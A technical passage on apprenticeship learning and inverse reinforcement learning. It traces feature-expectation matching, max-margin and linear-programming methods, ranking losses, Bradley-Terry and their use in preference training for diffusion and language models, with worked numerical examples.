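Alternatively, a person can look through the listed policies and choose one. At least one must perform within ε of the expert under the true reward, since the components of a mixture cannot all be worse than their average. With k features, a mixture never needs more than k + 1 policies, so the person has at most k + 1 to look through.

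### The projection method

Abbeel and Ng also gave a version of the loop that needs no quadratic program. It keeps a single running average μ̄ of the policies so far, starting at μ₀. In each round it sets w = μ_E − μ̄, finds the best policy for that w, and moves μ̄ towards the new policy's feature expectations μ_i, stopping at the point on the line that is closest to μ_E:

μ̄ ← μ̄ + α(μ_i − μ̄), where α = (μ_i − μ̄)·(μ_E − μ̄) / ‖μ_i − μ̄‖₂²

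Suppose a man walks his dog, and the two features are time by the river and time in the woods. He has three options. Staying at home has feature expectations of (0, 0), the river walk has (3, 0), and the woods walk, which starts along the river, has (1, 2). Every morning he tosses a coin to choose between the two walks, so his feature expectations are μ_E = (2, 1). The algorithm starts with staying at home, which is √5 ≈ 2.236 from μ_E.

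In the first round, w = (2, 1). The river walk scores 6 and the woods walk 4, so the algorithm adds the river walk. The step size is α = 6/9 = 2/3, which moves the average to (2, 0), at a distance of 1. The remaining difference is all in the second feature, so in the next round w = (0, 1). The woods walk now has the higher score, 2. The step size is α = 2/5, which moves the average to (1.6, 0.8).

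| Policy added | Weights w | Step size α | Average μ̄ | Distance to μ_E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home | none | none | (0, 0) | 2.236 |
| River | (2, 1) | 2/3 | (2, 0) | 1 |
| Woods | (0, 1) | 2/5 | (1.6, 0.8) | 0.447 |

After the river step, the mixture is one third home and two thirds river. The woods step multiplies both weights by 0.6 and gives the remaining 0.4 to the woods, so the final weights are 0.2 for home, 0.4 for the river and 0.4 for the woods. If the man cares only about the river, with w = (1, 0), his own policy is worth 2 and the mixture is worth 1.6. The loss of 0.4 is within the bound of 0.447.

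The projection method's apprentice stays at home one day in five, which the man never does. Staying at home was only the starting policy, but the method has no direct way to drop it. The max-margin version has margins of 2.236, 1 and 0, and its final quadratic program gives the policies weights of 0, 0.5 and 0.5, which match the man's feature expectations exactly.

Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues (2019) explained this slowness in *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe* by showing that the projection method is a case of the Frank-Wolfe algorithm of 1956. That algorithm minimises a convex function over a convex set by solving a series of linear problems, each of which is here an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem. A known variant adds "away steps", which take weight off a bad component. In the dog walker example, another ordinary step would go back towards the river and leave a distance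 of 0.372. An away step moves directly away from home, reduces home's weight to zero and lands on (2, 1).

With away steps, the number of rounds needed grows with log(1/ε), but the rate also depends on the problem's geometry and could be slow. Zahavy and colleagues found a clear advantage in experiments on a 5 × 5 grid and a driving simulator, with ten runs of each method. They also point out that an estimate of μ_E from a few recordings may be a point that no mixture can reach. In that case α can fall below 0 or above 1, and the algorithm has to set it to the nearer of the two to avoid negative probabilities in the mixture.

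### How many rounds and how many demonstrations

Abbeel and Ng proved that, with k features between 0 and 1, both versions stop after at most

n = O( k / ((1 − γ)²ε²) · log( k / ((1 − γ)ε) ) )

rounds. The proof follows the distance to μ_E. Each new policy is the best one for the current w, so it scores at least as well as the expert, and moving towards it brings the average closer. As long as the distance is above ε, each round multiplies it by at most √k / √(k + (1 − γ)²ε²). The distance starts at no more than √k/(1 − γ), and the number of rounds follows. (The Frank-Wolfe analysis removes the logarithm.)

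The expert's feature expectations also have to be estimated. To end up within ε of the expert with a probability of at least 1 − δ, it is enough to have

m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² · log(2k/δ)

recorded trajectories. Half of the permitted error goes to the estimate of μ_E and half to the loop.

Neither bound depends on the number of states. Recordings of good driving could never cover every traffic situation, but they only have to be enough to estimate k averages accurately. But the bounds are very pessimistic. With 64 features, an error of 5 per cent of the largest possible value and δ = 0.05, the second formula requires about 400,000 demonstrations. The rate in the proof gives about 260,000 rounds for the same error, even if μ_E is known exactly.

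Both results also assume that reinforcement learning finds the best policy in every round. Ambainis and Lim (2025) show in *Quantum Algorithm for Apprenticeship Learning* that if it only comes within ε_RL of the best, the ε² in the bound on rounds becomes ε² − ε_RL, so ε_RL must be smaller than ε². For an overall error of 0.1, each policy must be within 0.01 of optimal. It matters less if the reward is not quite linear in the features, because the guarantee then weakens in proportion to the largest error of the linear fit in any state.

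### The grid and the highway

Abbeel and Ng's first tests used grids of 128 by 128 squares, divided into 64 regions of 16 by 16. Each region had its own feature and a 10 per cent chance of carrying a reward. Moves failed 30 per cent of the time and sent the agent in a random direction. Given the exact μ_E, the two versions of the loop converged at similar speeds over 40 runs of up to 30 rounds, with the projection method slightly faster.

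Abbeel and Ng then estimated μ_E from recorded trajectories and compared the results with three simple ways of copying the expert. One repeated the expert's action in any square where the expert had been seen and moved at random elsewhere. Because there were 16,384 squares, this method needed a great many trajectories to cover most of them. The other two learned a single rule for each region, which took less data, but these rules were too crude to match the expert's performance with any amount of data. The loop came close to the expert's performance with only a few trajectories, and did better still when Abbeel and Ng specified which regions had rewards.

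This was a favourable test, because the expert was optimal and the true reward was exactly linear in the features. The driving experiment used a human demonstrator. The car travels at a fixed 25 metres per second, faster than all the other traffic, and can steer into any of three lanes or onto the grass on either side. The features record which of these five positions the car is in and its distance from the nearest car in its lane. One of the researchers drove for two minutes in each of five styles, some of them deliberately bad. "Nice" avoids collisions and prefers the right lane, while "nasty" hits as many cars as possible. Two more styles keep to the right lane and the grass beside it, one avoiding the cars there and the other hitting them. The last stays in the middle lane and ignores the other cars.

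The researchers ran 30 rounds for each style and then picked one policy per style by inspection. The table shows the share of driving time spent in collisions, the share spent in the demonstrator's most-used position, and the weight on collisions that produced the chosen policy.

| Style | Collisions: driver | Collisions: learned | Main position | Time there: driver | Time there: learned | Collision weight |
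|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nice | 0% | 0.01% | Right lane | 59.8% | 60.4% | −0.077 |
| Nasty | 11.7% | 13.3% | Right lane | 47.0% | 57.6% | 0.234 |
| Right lane, nice | 0% | 0% | Right lane | 70.6% | 74.5% | −0.106 |
| Right lane, nasty | 6.0% | 5.7% | Right verge | 70.6% | 73.3% | 0.108 |
| Middle lane | 6.0% | 5.4% | Middle lane | 100% | 100% | 0.009 |

The learned policies resemble the demonstrations, and the signs of the weights mostly make sense. Collisions have a negative weight for the two careful styles, a clearly positive weight for the two aggressive styles, and a weight near zero for the driver who ignored other cars. However, the nasty demonstrator spent 47 per cent of the time in the middle lane, against 32 per cent for the learned policy. Some mismatch is expected, because these are single policies and the guarantee of a close match applies to the mixture. It is also impossible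 to measure how well the policies did under the demonstrator's true reward, because nobody had written one down.

### A match without a reward

Abbeel and Ng warned that their algorithm does not necessarily recover the expert's reward, and the dog walker example shows how far off the weights can be. Under (2, 1), the river walk is worth 6 and his coin toss only 5. Under (0, 1), the woods walk is worth 2 and his coin toss only 1. His coin toss is not optimal under either set of weights, yet together they led to a fairly good imitation of him. The loop chooses weights that distinguish the expert from the policies on its list, and those weights need not explain the expert's behavior. The only non-zero weights that make his coin toss optimal are positive and equal, such as (1, 1).

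This causes a problem if the environment changes. Suppose the cyclist's bridge now stands open every morning, so that the canal route has feature expectations of (0, 1.71). An apprentice that still aims for the old target of (0, 1.305) can no longer reach it. The nearest mixture takes the main road on about 22 per cent of mornings. Under either set of weights from the first section, the cyclist would take the same route every morning, so the apprentice is wrong in both cases. Predicting what she would do in the new environment requires her reward, because the feature expectations describe only what she achieved in the old one.

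*Non-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Successor Feature Matching* (2024) drops the explicit reward and updates the policy directly so that its expected features move towards the expert's. It also learns the features, because a hand-picked set may not be rich enough to represent the expert's reward.

The mixtures have a related explanation. For any reward, some deterministic policy is optimal, and reinforcement learning typically returns one of these. The feature expectations of such policies are the corners of the set of points that an agent can reach. The dog walker's (2, 1) lies halfway along an edge between two corners, so no single deterministic policy matches it. Better weights would not help, because even under (1, 1), which makes his coin toss optimal, taking the river walk every day is also optimal. Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues (2021) prove in *Reward is Enough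 for Convex MDPs* that, for some goals of this kind, no fixed reward has exactly the desired behaviour as its set of optimal policies, so their algorithm also averages over a sequence of policies.

The feature expectations of an expert who makes mistakes may lie in the interior of the achievable set, where many different mixtures match them equally well. Abbeel and Ng offer no principle for choosing among these mixtures. Maximum-entropy IRL later provided one by picking the matching distribution over behaviours with the highest entropy. A mixture may also behave unlike the expert on any given day. If speed is the only feature, an apprentice could match a driver who keeps to a moderate speed by driving very fast on some days and very slowly on others. Both would have the same expected reward under a linear reward function, but the difference could matter a great deal to the driver.

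Matching also reproduces the expert's faults. Syed and Schapire point out in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* that the guarantee makes the apprentice perform neither much better nor much worse than the expert. In their driving simulator, a deliberately bad demonstrator drove slowly, with 2.23 collisions and 8 departures from the road per second. The projection method reproduced all of these figures.

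If the apprentice cannot reproduce some part of the expert's behaviour, it may perform much worse than the expert. Arbital gives the example of a video game in which the human player sometimes collects a star and the learning algorithm cannot. Collecting stars is then the easiest way to tell the two apart, so the loop puts the reward's weight on stars. An agent trained on that reward may chase stars and finish with very few points, even if it could have scored as highly as the human. Abbeel and Ng's proof excludes this case by assuming that reinforcement learning can always find a policy at least as good as the expert's.

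### One linear program

Syed and Schapire's remedy was to use prior knowledge about the direction of each feature. If everyone agrees that speed is good and collisions are bad, the features can be defined so that more of each is better, and the weights can be restricted to non-negative numbers that add up to 1. The apprentice then looks for the policy with the best worst case relative to the expert:

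v* = max over π of min over w of [ w·μ(π) − w·μ_E ]

The worst case puts all the weight on the feature on which the apprentice does worst relative to the expert. v* is never negative, because the apprentice could always copy the expert, and it can be positive. Suppose the dog walker stays at home on a third of mornings and his feature expectations are (1, 1). Abbeel and Ng's method would match those expectations. If both the river and the woods are known to be good, an apprentice can take the river walk a quarter of the time and the woods walk the rest of the time. The apprentice's feature expectations are then (1.5, 1.5), and it beats the dog walker by 0.5 under every permitted reward.

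Syed and Schapire solved this problem with a loop whose number of rounds grows as log k, compared with k log k in Abbeel and Ng's bound. When the bad driver was the expert, their apprentice drove at medium speed without hitting anything or leaving the road. An observer who doesn't know whether a feature is good or bad can include both the feature and its negative. Doing this for every feature makes v* zero, and the method reduces to imitation.

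Their loop still returned a mixture of policies. *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming* (Syed, Bowling and Schapire, 2008) replaced the loop with a single linear program that returns one stationary policy, whose action probabilities depend only on the current state. Abbeel and Ng had suggested at the end of their paper that something like this might be possible.

The unknowns in the program are the numbers x(s, a), the expected discounted number of times that the agent is in state s and takes action a. These numbers are the policy's occupancy measure. Feature expectations are linear in them, since each one is the sum of the feature's values multiplied by the visits. As *Stochastic convex optimization for provably efficient apprenticeship learning* (2022) explains, the apprentice's problem is not convex in the action probabilities but becomes convex when written in terms of visits.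 The program is:

maximise B

subject to B ≤ Σ_{s,a} φ_i(s, a) x(s, a) − μ_E,i for every feature i

Σ_a x(s, a) = p₀(s) + γ Σ_{s′,a′} P(s | s′, a′) x(s′, a′) for every state s

x(s, a) ≥ 0 for every s and a

The first constraint makes B the apprentice's smallest advantage over the expert on any feature. The second is a bookkeeping rule: the visits to a state must equal the probability p₀(s) of starting there plus the discounted visits that arrive from elsewhere. Syed and colleagues show that any numbers that satisfy this rule and are not negative are the visits of some stationary policy, which is

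π(a | s) = x(s, a) / Σ_a′ x(s, a′)

The same formula turns any mixture into a stationary policy, including the mixtures from Abbeel and Ng's loop. Suppose an agent starts in A in the two-state world from the previous section, with γ = 0.9. In half of its runs it stays in A forever, and in the other half it switches to B at once and stays there. The first behaviour gives 10 discounted visits to A, and the second gives 1 to A and 9 to B. On average, the discounted counts are 5 for staying in A, 0.5 for switching and 4.5 for staying in B. The equivalent stationary policy therefore stays in A with a probability of 5/5.5, or about 91 per cent, at every step. If the agent tossed a fair coin at every step instead, it would leave A far too soon to match these averages.

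The program was much faster than the loop. On grids like Abbeel and Ng's, Syed and colleagues measured the time each method took to reach 95 per cent of the expert's value. On a 48 by 48 grid with a separate feature for every square, the program took 11 seconds and the fastest version of the loop took 1,128 seconds. The advantage was smaller with fewer features. On a 256 by 256 grid with 64 features, the program took 589 seconds and the loop took 1,470.

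The loop did better when the expert was far from optimal. In a driving simulator with features for speed, avoiding collisions and staying on the road, Syed and colleagues created three experts, each perfect on one feature and mediocre on the others. They scored the experts and their apprentices under 10,000 randomly drawn rewards.

| Expert | Expert's value | Linear program | Loop |
|---|---|---|---|
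| Fastest possible | 8.25 | 8.84 | 9.83 |
| No collisions | 6.32 | 7.26 | 8.76 |
| Never off the road | 7.49 | 8.12 | 9.74 |

Both methods beat every expert, but the loop did so by a wider margin, even though the two have the same theoretical guarantee. The program can fall behind because of its objective. No policy can drive faster than the fastest expert, so the smallest advantage B cannot rise above zero. Every policy that matches that expert's speed and is no worse on the other two features is then optimal, including the expert's own policy. The objective does not rank the better ones above the rest. Syed and colleagues suggest that a good rule for breaking such ties would improve the method.

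## From expert demonstrations to pairs of outputs

The methods of the last two sections impose one constraint in different forms. The expert's policy must outscore the alternatives by a margin M under the learned reward:

w·μ(π_E) ≥ w·μ(π) + M for all policies π other than π_E

No weights can satisfy this constraint for every policy, because a policy that copies the expert in 999 runs out of 1,000 scores only slightly below the expert, and other policies come closer still. The algorithms therefore apply the constraint only to a finite list of policies. Preference pairs give the same constraint with an even shorter list.

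### One prompt, one step

Suppose a prompt is the only state and a complete output is the only action, after which the episode ends. There are no later rewards to discount, so a policy's feature expectations are just the average features of the outputs it gives:

μ(π) = Σ_o π(o) h(o)

Here h(o) is a list of numbers that describes the output o. For language models, it is usually an embedding, the few thousand numbers that a model's last layers compute from the prompt and the output.

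A policy that always returns o+ has feature expectations of h(o+), and one that always returns o− has h(o−). If the expert returns o+, the constraint becomes w·h(o+) ≥ w·h(o−) + M for every other output o−. That is still far too many. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are about 10⁹⁴ outputs of 20 tokens. A preference pair supplies one of them, and the max-margin method keeps only that one:

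w·(h(o+) − h(o−)) ≥ M for each pair

A single step has no transitions, so there are no dynamics to model. Dynamics would not be much of an obstacle even if text generation were treated as a sequence of steps. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, describe token-by-token generation as an MDP in which the next state is the current text with one more token at the end. The transitions are deterministic and known, and only the reward is missing. Planning is no longer needed either, since nobody has to compute what a different policy would have done, and neither is the loop that collected such policies one at a time.

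The price is that the constraint covers only the alternatives in the data. For example, suppose a tenant compares drafts of a letter to her landlord about a broken boiler, and h counts relevant facts and polite phrases. She prefers the first draft in each of these pairs:

| Pair | Extra facts in o+ | Extra polite phrases in o+ | Score difference with w = (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 |
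| B | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 1 | 4 |

Weights of (1, 1) satisfy all three constraints with M = 1. Under these weights, a letter with no facts and twenty polite phrases scores 20, while one with five facts and three polite phrases scores 8. No pair included a letter like the first, so no constraint rules this out. Abbeel and Ng's loop would have found that letter in its next round and added it to the list, just as Ng and Russell's loop found the park detour for the cyclist. A developer who trains a language model on the learned reward runs the same search but doesn't add the letters it finds to the list.

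### The ranking support vector machine

Fitting such constraints with the shortest possible weight vector is an older method from outside reinforcement learning, the ranking support vector machine. Its program is:

minimise ½‖w‖² + C Σ_n ξ_n

subject to w·(h(o_n+) − h(o_n−)) ≥ 1 − ξ_n and ξ_n ≥ 0 for every pair n

Here ξ_n is the slack of pair n, and C sets the weight of the total slack relative to the norm. The margin of 1 is a convention, because changing it to M just multiplies the weights by M if C is also multiplied by M. Written with the hinge loss, the program minimises ½‖w‖² + C Σ_n max(0, 1 − x_n), where x_n is the score difference of pair n.

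The program is an ordinary support vector machine whose data points are the differences h(o+) − h(o−), all labelled as positive. The offset b again cancels. In the tenant's case, with a C large enough to rule out slack, pair A requires the weight on politeness to be at least 1. Pair B then requires the weight on facts to be at least 1, so (1, 1) is the shortest solution. Pair C exceeds the required margin, so deleting it would not change the solution. Pairs A and B are the support vectors, the data points that determine the solution.

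Ralf Herbrich and colleagues developed this approach around 2000 for data with ordered grades, such as poor, fair and good. Thorsten Joachims applied it to search engines in 2002. If a user skipped two results and clicked on the third, he counted the third as better than both, which gave him preference pairs without asking anyone to judge the results.

### Comparisons in reinforcement learning

Akrour and colleagues were among the first to bring such comparisons into reinforcement learning, with preference-based policy learning in 2011. In their method, a robot demonstrates a policy, an expert ranks it against earlier ones, and a score fitted to the ranking guides the search for the next policy. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2024) write in *A Survey on Human Preference Learning for Large Language Models* that many later studies also modelled preferences through "learning to rank", the field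 that includes the ranking support vector machine.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) note in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* that Akrour's group worked on small discrete problems and on continuous ones with four degrees of freedom. On these problems the group could assume a reward linear in hand-coded features, and their experts compared whole trajectories. Christiano and colleagues wanted to train simulated robots with dozens of degrees of freedom and to play Atari games from the screen. They replaced the linear reward with a neural network and the whole trajectories with clips of one or two seconds. Contractors took three to five seconds to judge a pair, so the researchers could collect about a hundred times as many comparisons as their predecessors with less than ten times the human effort. Between half an hour and five hours of judgements was enough for most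 of the original tasks. About an hour was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip, a task whose reward is hard to write by hand.

Their system runs three processes at the same time. The policy learns from the current reward network and produces new clips, people compare some of those clips, and the reward network learns from all the comparisons so far. This brings back part of the loop over policies. If the current reward has a flaw, the policy tends to exploit it, and the resulting behaviour then appears in the clips people compare. In the tenant's example, the grovelling letter would appear in a pair, and people would prefer the other letter. Christiano and colleagues report that collecting comparisons during training stopped the policy from exploiting weaknesses of the learned reward.

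Such a system can also learn from demonstrations. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) describes how Ibarz and colleagues did this in 2018 by assuming that a human's trajectory is always better than the agent's. Each demonstration then becomes the preferred half of a pair without anyone comparing the two.

*Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019), by Brown and colleagues, introduced T-REX, which instead ranks the demonstrations against one another. As *TROFI* (2025) restates the constraint, the learned rewards along a higher-ranked trajectory must add up to more than those along a lower-ranked one. Training uses random excerpts of the trajectories, so a few demonstrations yield many pairs.

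A ranking can help the learner surpass the demonstrator, which matching feature expectations cannot do. Suppose recordings of a robot walking two, four and six metres are ranked by distance. A reward that increases with distance fits the ranking, and a policy trained on it may walk much further than six metres. Brown and colleagues tested T-REX on three simulated locomotion tasks with deliberately poor demonstrations. On two of the tasks, HalfCheetah and Hopper, the learned policies did significantly better than the demonstrations at every level of demonstration quality. This extrapolation relies on the trend in the ranking continuing beyond the demonstrations, as it does for walking distance but would not for the number of polite phrases in a response.

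T-REX starts from an inequality between scores but does not use the hinge loss. *SLOT-V* (2022), which adapts T-REX to robot arms, describes the fitting as binary classification with a cross-entropy loss. Christiano and colleagues use the same loss, which comes from a probabilistic model of choice with a separate history in IRL.

### Maximum entropy and Bradley-Terry

Of all the policies that match the expert's feature expectations, maximum-entropy IRL chooses the most random one. In the one-step setting, it looks for the probabilities P(o) that maximise the entropy

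−Σ_o P(o) log P(o)

subject to Σ_o P(o) h(o) = μ_E, with the probabilities adding up to 1. Attaching a vector of multipliers w to the matching constraint and setting the derivative for each P(o) to zero gives

P(o) = exp(w·h(o)) / Z

where Z is the sum of exp(w·h(o)) over all outputs. The multipliers act as the weights of a linear reward, and each extra unit of reward makes an output e ≈ 2.72 times as likely. To find the weights, an algorithm alternates between computing the policy for the current weights and moving the weights a small step towards μ_E − μ(π). Planning therefore remains part of the method.

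In problems with several steps and some chance, the entropy should include only the randomness of the agent's own choices. Gleave and Toyer (2022) explain in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that including the environment's randomness would bias the model towards actions with uncertain and possibly risky outcomes. When transitions are deterministic, as in text generation, the entropy is the same either way.

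The model treats an expert's suboptimal actions as random mistakes, which are rarer the more reward they lose. If the cyclist takes the main road one morning in five, the odds are four to one in favour of the canal, so the canal's reward must be higher by log 4, or about 1.39. Weights of (−1, −1) give a difference of only 0.495, and she would take the main road on 38 per cent of mornings. Weights of about (−2.8, −2.8) fit her behaviour. The size of the weights measures how consistently she chooses, whereas a max-margin method fixes it by convention.

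Now suppose that someone must choose between just two outputs, with probabilities in the same proportion as before. The sum Z cancels, leaving

P(o+ preferred) = exp(R(o+)) / (exp(R(o+)) + exp(R(o−))) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

where x is the score difference. This is the Bradley-Terry model, and the negative logarithm of this probability is the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−x)). Restricting the choice to a pair removes the sum over 10⁹⁴ outputs here, as it removed the 10⁹⁴ constraints from the max-margin problem.

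When people disagree about a pair, the size of the majority affects the weight learned with the logistic loss, while the hinge loss can give the same weight for a small majority as for a large one. Suppose three out of four people prefer the politer letter in pair A. If this is the only pair and there is no penalty on the norm, the logistic loss is smallest when the weight on politeness is log 3, or about 1.1, which predicts the observed 75 per cent. If 99 out of 100 people preferred the politer letter, the weight would be log 99, or about 4.6. The hinge loss with M = 1 gives a weight of 1 in both cases.

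Both losses grow roughly in proportion to the size of an error, so one careless click on a pair with an obvious answer can have a large effect. Christiano and colleagues assume a 10 per cent chance that a judge answers at random, arguing that people make some mistakes at a constant rate however obvious the answer is. Under this assumption, the probability of the recorded answer never falls below 5 per cent, so the loss never exceeds about 3.

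| Score difference x | Hinge loss, M = 1 | Logistic loss | Logistic loss with 10% random answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 11 | 10.0 | 3.0 |
| −2 | 3 | 2.13 | 1.85 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.007 | 0.06 |

Sun and van der Schaar point out that researchers chose the Bradley-Terry model for language models on heuristic grounds. For many uses, such as picking the best of several answers, only the order of the scores matters. A classifier can learn that order by treating preferred answers as positive examples and rejected ones as negative. They report that this often works better than Bradley-Terry when the labels are noisy.

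### From the logistic loss to the widest margin

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that the hinge and logistic losses eventually select the same reward when scores are linear and the data contain no contradictions. This holds even though the hinge loss is zero beyond the margin, while the logistic loss keeps falling.

Their theorem concerns data points x_n that some w can separate, meaning that w·x_n is positive for all of them. There is no offset, so the differences h(o+) − h(o−) can serve as the data points. Once w orders every pair correctly, making it longer always reduces the logistic loss, so the loss has no minimum and the weights grow forever. What settles down is their direction. With a small enough fixed step size and any starting point, gradient descent on the logistic loss gives

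w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t)

after t steps. Here ŵ is the max-margin solution, the shortest vector with w·x_n ≥ 1 for every n. The remainder ρ(t) grows so slowly, if at all, that w(t) ends up pointing in the direction of ŵ. Nothing in the loss mentions a margin or a norm.

This happens because the loss has an exponential tail, which makes a pair with a large score difference x contribute to the gradient roughly in proportion to e^(−x). With weights of (3, 3), the tenant's pairs A and B have score differences of 3, and pair C has one of 12. Pair C's multiplier in the gradient is about 1/7,700 of theirs. As the weights grow, only the pairs with the smallest score differences, the support vectors, still contribute meaningfully to the gradient.

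The convergence is very slow. For the tenant's three pairs and a step size of 0.5, the formulas of Soudry and colleagues give weights of about (log t − 0.55, log t − 1.10) after t steps.

| Steps | Approximate weights | Angle to the max-margin direction | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | (4.06, 3.51) | 4.2° | 0.04 |
| 10,000 | (8.66, 8.11) | 1.9° | 0.0004 |
| 1,000,000 | (13.27, 12.72) | 1.2° | 0.000004 |

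Between the first row and the last, the loss falls by a factor of 10,000, but the angle falls by a factor of only about 3.4. Soudry and colleagues suggest that this is why continuing to train a classifier can help even after it has stopped making errors on its training data. The margin may still be growing, and *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) notes that standard bounds imply that predictors with a large margin generalise well.

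In *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2018) showed that the result holds for a large family of losses whose tails shrink faster than any polynomial, but not for losses with heavier tails. They also proved that, with the exponential loss, taking larger and larger steps can speed up convergence to a rate of log(t)/√t.

A real reward model may be far from meeting the theorem's conditions. The theorem requires the pairs to be separable. This is easy to satisfy when there are fewer pairs than embedding dimensions, because if the difference vectors are linearly independent, some w gives every pair any chosen score difference. When there are many pairs and the judges contradict each other, no w fits them all. Soudry and colleagues also warn that the bias is specific to gradient descent and that adaptive optimisers such as Adam, a standard choice for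 neural networks, change it. A fixed penalty on the norm also generally leads to a different solution. Christiano and colleagues used such a penalty, adjusted to keep the loss on held-out comparisons between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss.

The theorem also assumes a fixed embedding, although developers often train the whole network. *Position: Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research* (2026) credits Lyu and Li with extending the result in 2020 to homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the weights by a constant multiplies the output by a power of that constant. Lyu and Li also observed growing margins in small image classifiers. These results weaken the claim that only the hinge loss produces a max-margin reward, though they don't make the hinge and logistic losses interchangeable in practice.

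### Preferred images against the model's own

Wu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Ranking-based Preference Optimization for Diffusion Models from Implicit User Feedback*, bring back the generated alternatives of classical IRL. Their method, Diffusion-DRO, trains diffusion models, which create an image by removing noise from a random pattern in many small steps. It treats preferred images as demonstrations and compares them with images that the model is currently producing. The constraint is the one from apprenticeship learning with a margin of zero:

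E[r(preferred image)] ≥ E[r(model's own image)]

Abbeel and Ng would have alternated between fitting r and finding the best policy for it. Wu and colleagues avoid the planning step by writing the reward in terms of a second diffusion model p_φ:

R_φ = β log(p_φ / p_ref) + β log Z

Here p_ref is the original model, and β is the strength of a penalty for departing from it. With this penalty, the best policy for any reward R is proportional to p_ref exp(R/β). Substituting R_φ gives p_φ itself, so training the reward also trains the policy. The term with Z depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in the comparison.

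The probabilities of the denoising steps then turn into squared errors. An image has a high reward if p_φ predicts the noise in it better than p_ref does. Let x be the improvement on the preferred image minus the improvement on the model's own image, where the policy's own noise prediction serves as the correct answer. Simply maximising x has two effects. It trains p_φ to denoise the preferred images, as ordinary fine-tuning would, and it pushes p_φ away from what the current policy produces. To stop this from going too far, Wu and colleagues use the loss

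max(m, −x)

where m is a threshold that they set in advance. Subtracting the constant m leaves max(0, −m − x), which is the hinge loss with a required margin of M = −m. Once a comparison reaches the margin, it no longer affects the training. After a set number of steps, the policy becomes a copy of the latest p_φ, and the alternatives improve along with it.

For expert demonstrations, Wu and colleagues used the 500 images in a public dataset that were ranked highest by HPSv2, an automated predictor of human preferences. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on these images and compared the results with several baselines, using four other automated scores and a survey of human judges on different prompts. The table shows the percentage of comparisons that Diffusion-DRO won. DPO and KTO, which learn from human judgements without a separate reward model, both started here from a model already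 fine-tuned on the 500 images.

| Baseline | PickScore | Aesthetic score | CLIP score | ImageReward | Human judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 87.8 | 85.2 | 48.4 | 88.6 | 75.0 |
| Fine-tuning on the 500 images | 71.2 | 58.0 | 66.4 | 57.8 | not tested |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 64.0 | 55.0 | 59.0 | 56.2 | 56.7 |
| Fine-tuning, then KTO | 70.2 | 58.6 | 64.0 | 58.6 | 66.7 |

The comparison with plain fine-tuning is the most informative, because both methods learned from the same 500 images and differ mainly in whether they also use the model's own images as alternatives. The gain is clear on PickScore and modest on the aesthetic score and ImageReward. Leaving HPSv2 out of the evaluation avoids the most obvious circularity, but several of these scores come from models trained to predict similar human preferences. The human judgements are therefore more convincing, and they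 also favour the method, though only narrowly over DPO.

### Objectives for language models

Most IRL for language models does not use a hinge loss. In their survey, Sun and van der Schaar count RLHF as IRL because it infers a reward from human judgements. RLHF's standard objective is the Bradley-Terry likelihood. They also include direct preference optimisation (DPO), which expresses the reward through the policy's probabilities, much as Wu and colleagues do, and so needs no separate reward model. DPO applies the logistic loss to the difference in reward between the two outputs. Studies they cite found that carefully tuned RLHF can outperform DPO, but that DPO is more stable.

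When only demonstrations are available, the simplest approach is supervised fine-tuning, which makes the demonstrated answers more probable but produces no explicit reward. To get a reward, researchers train a classifier D to distinguish demonstrations from the model's own outputs and use log D − log(1 − D). The classifier and imitator compete as in the previous section, but with a logistic loss instead of the quadratic program.

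Cheng, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Reward Scaling for LLM Alignment*, a paper for the ICLR conference in 2026, train rewards for safe refusals from demonstrations in seven categories of harmful requests. Their objective looks much like a max-margin one. For a demonstration y and an output ỹ of the policy π, it is

max over r of min over π of E[ (r(y) − r(ỹ))/β + KL(π ‖ π_ref) ]

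where the KL term measures how far the policy has moved from a reference model π_ref. The reward should make the gap large, while the policy should make it small without moving too far.

Cheng and colleagues rely on a proof by Li and colleagues that this is equivalent to maximising the likelihood of the demonstrations. The policy that attains the inner minimum is proportional to π_ref exp(r/β). The objective for one demonstration is then r(y)/β − log Z, where Z is the sum of π_ref exp(r/β) over all outputs. This is the log-probability of y under that policy, apart from a term that does not involve the reward. As β approaches zero, the policy concentrates on the highest-scoring output, and β times the objective approaches the gap in reward between the demonstration and the best alternative. The maximum-entropy and max-margin objectives are therefore two ends of one family, and β sets how much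 the lower-scoring alternatives count.

In *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (ICML 2026), Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025) also start from the gap between the expert's expected reward and the policy's. They learn a reward for the steps of a chain of reasoning, but fit it as a classifier with cross-entropy.

Fanconi and colleagues found a problem with the usual choice of negative examples. If every expert text is positive and every model text is negative, the classifier can succeed by recognising the expert's style. The same risk arises whenever a method assumes that reference answers are better than the model's own, as Jiang and colleagues report of APO and SPIN. Fanconi and colleagues therefore count a model text as positive if it reaches the same final answer as the expert. They also add copies of the expert texts with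 deliberate reasoning errors to the negative examples. Style alone no longer separates the two groups, although a model text with a correct answer and faulty reasoning still counts as positive.

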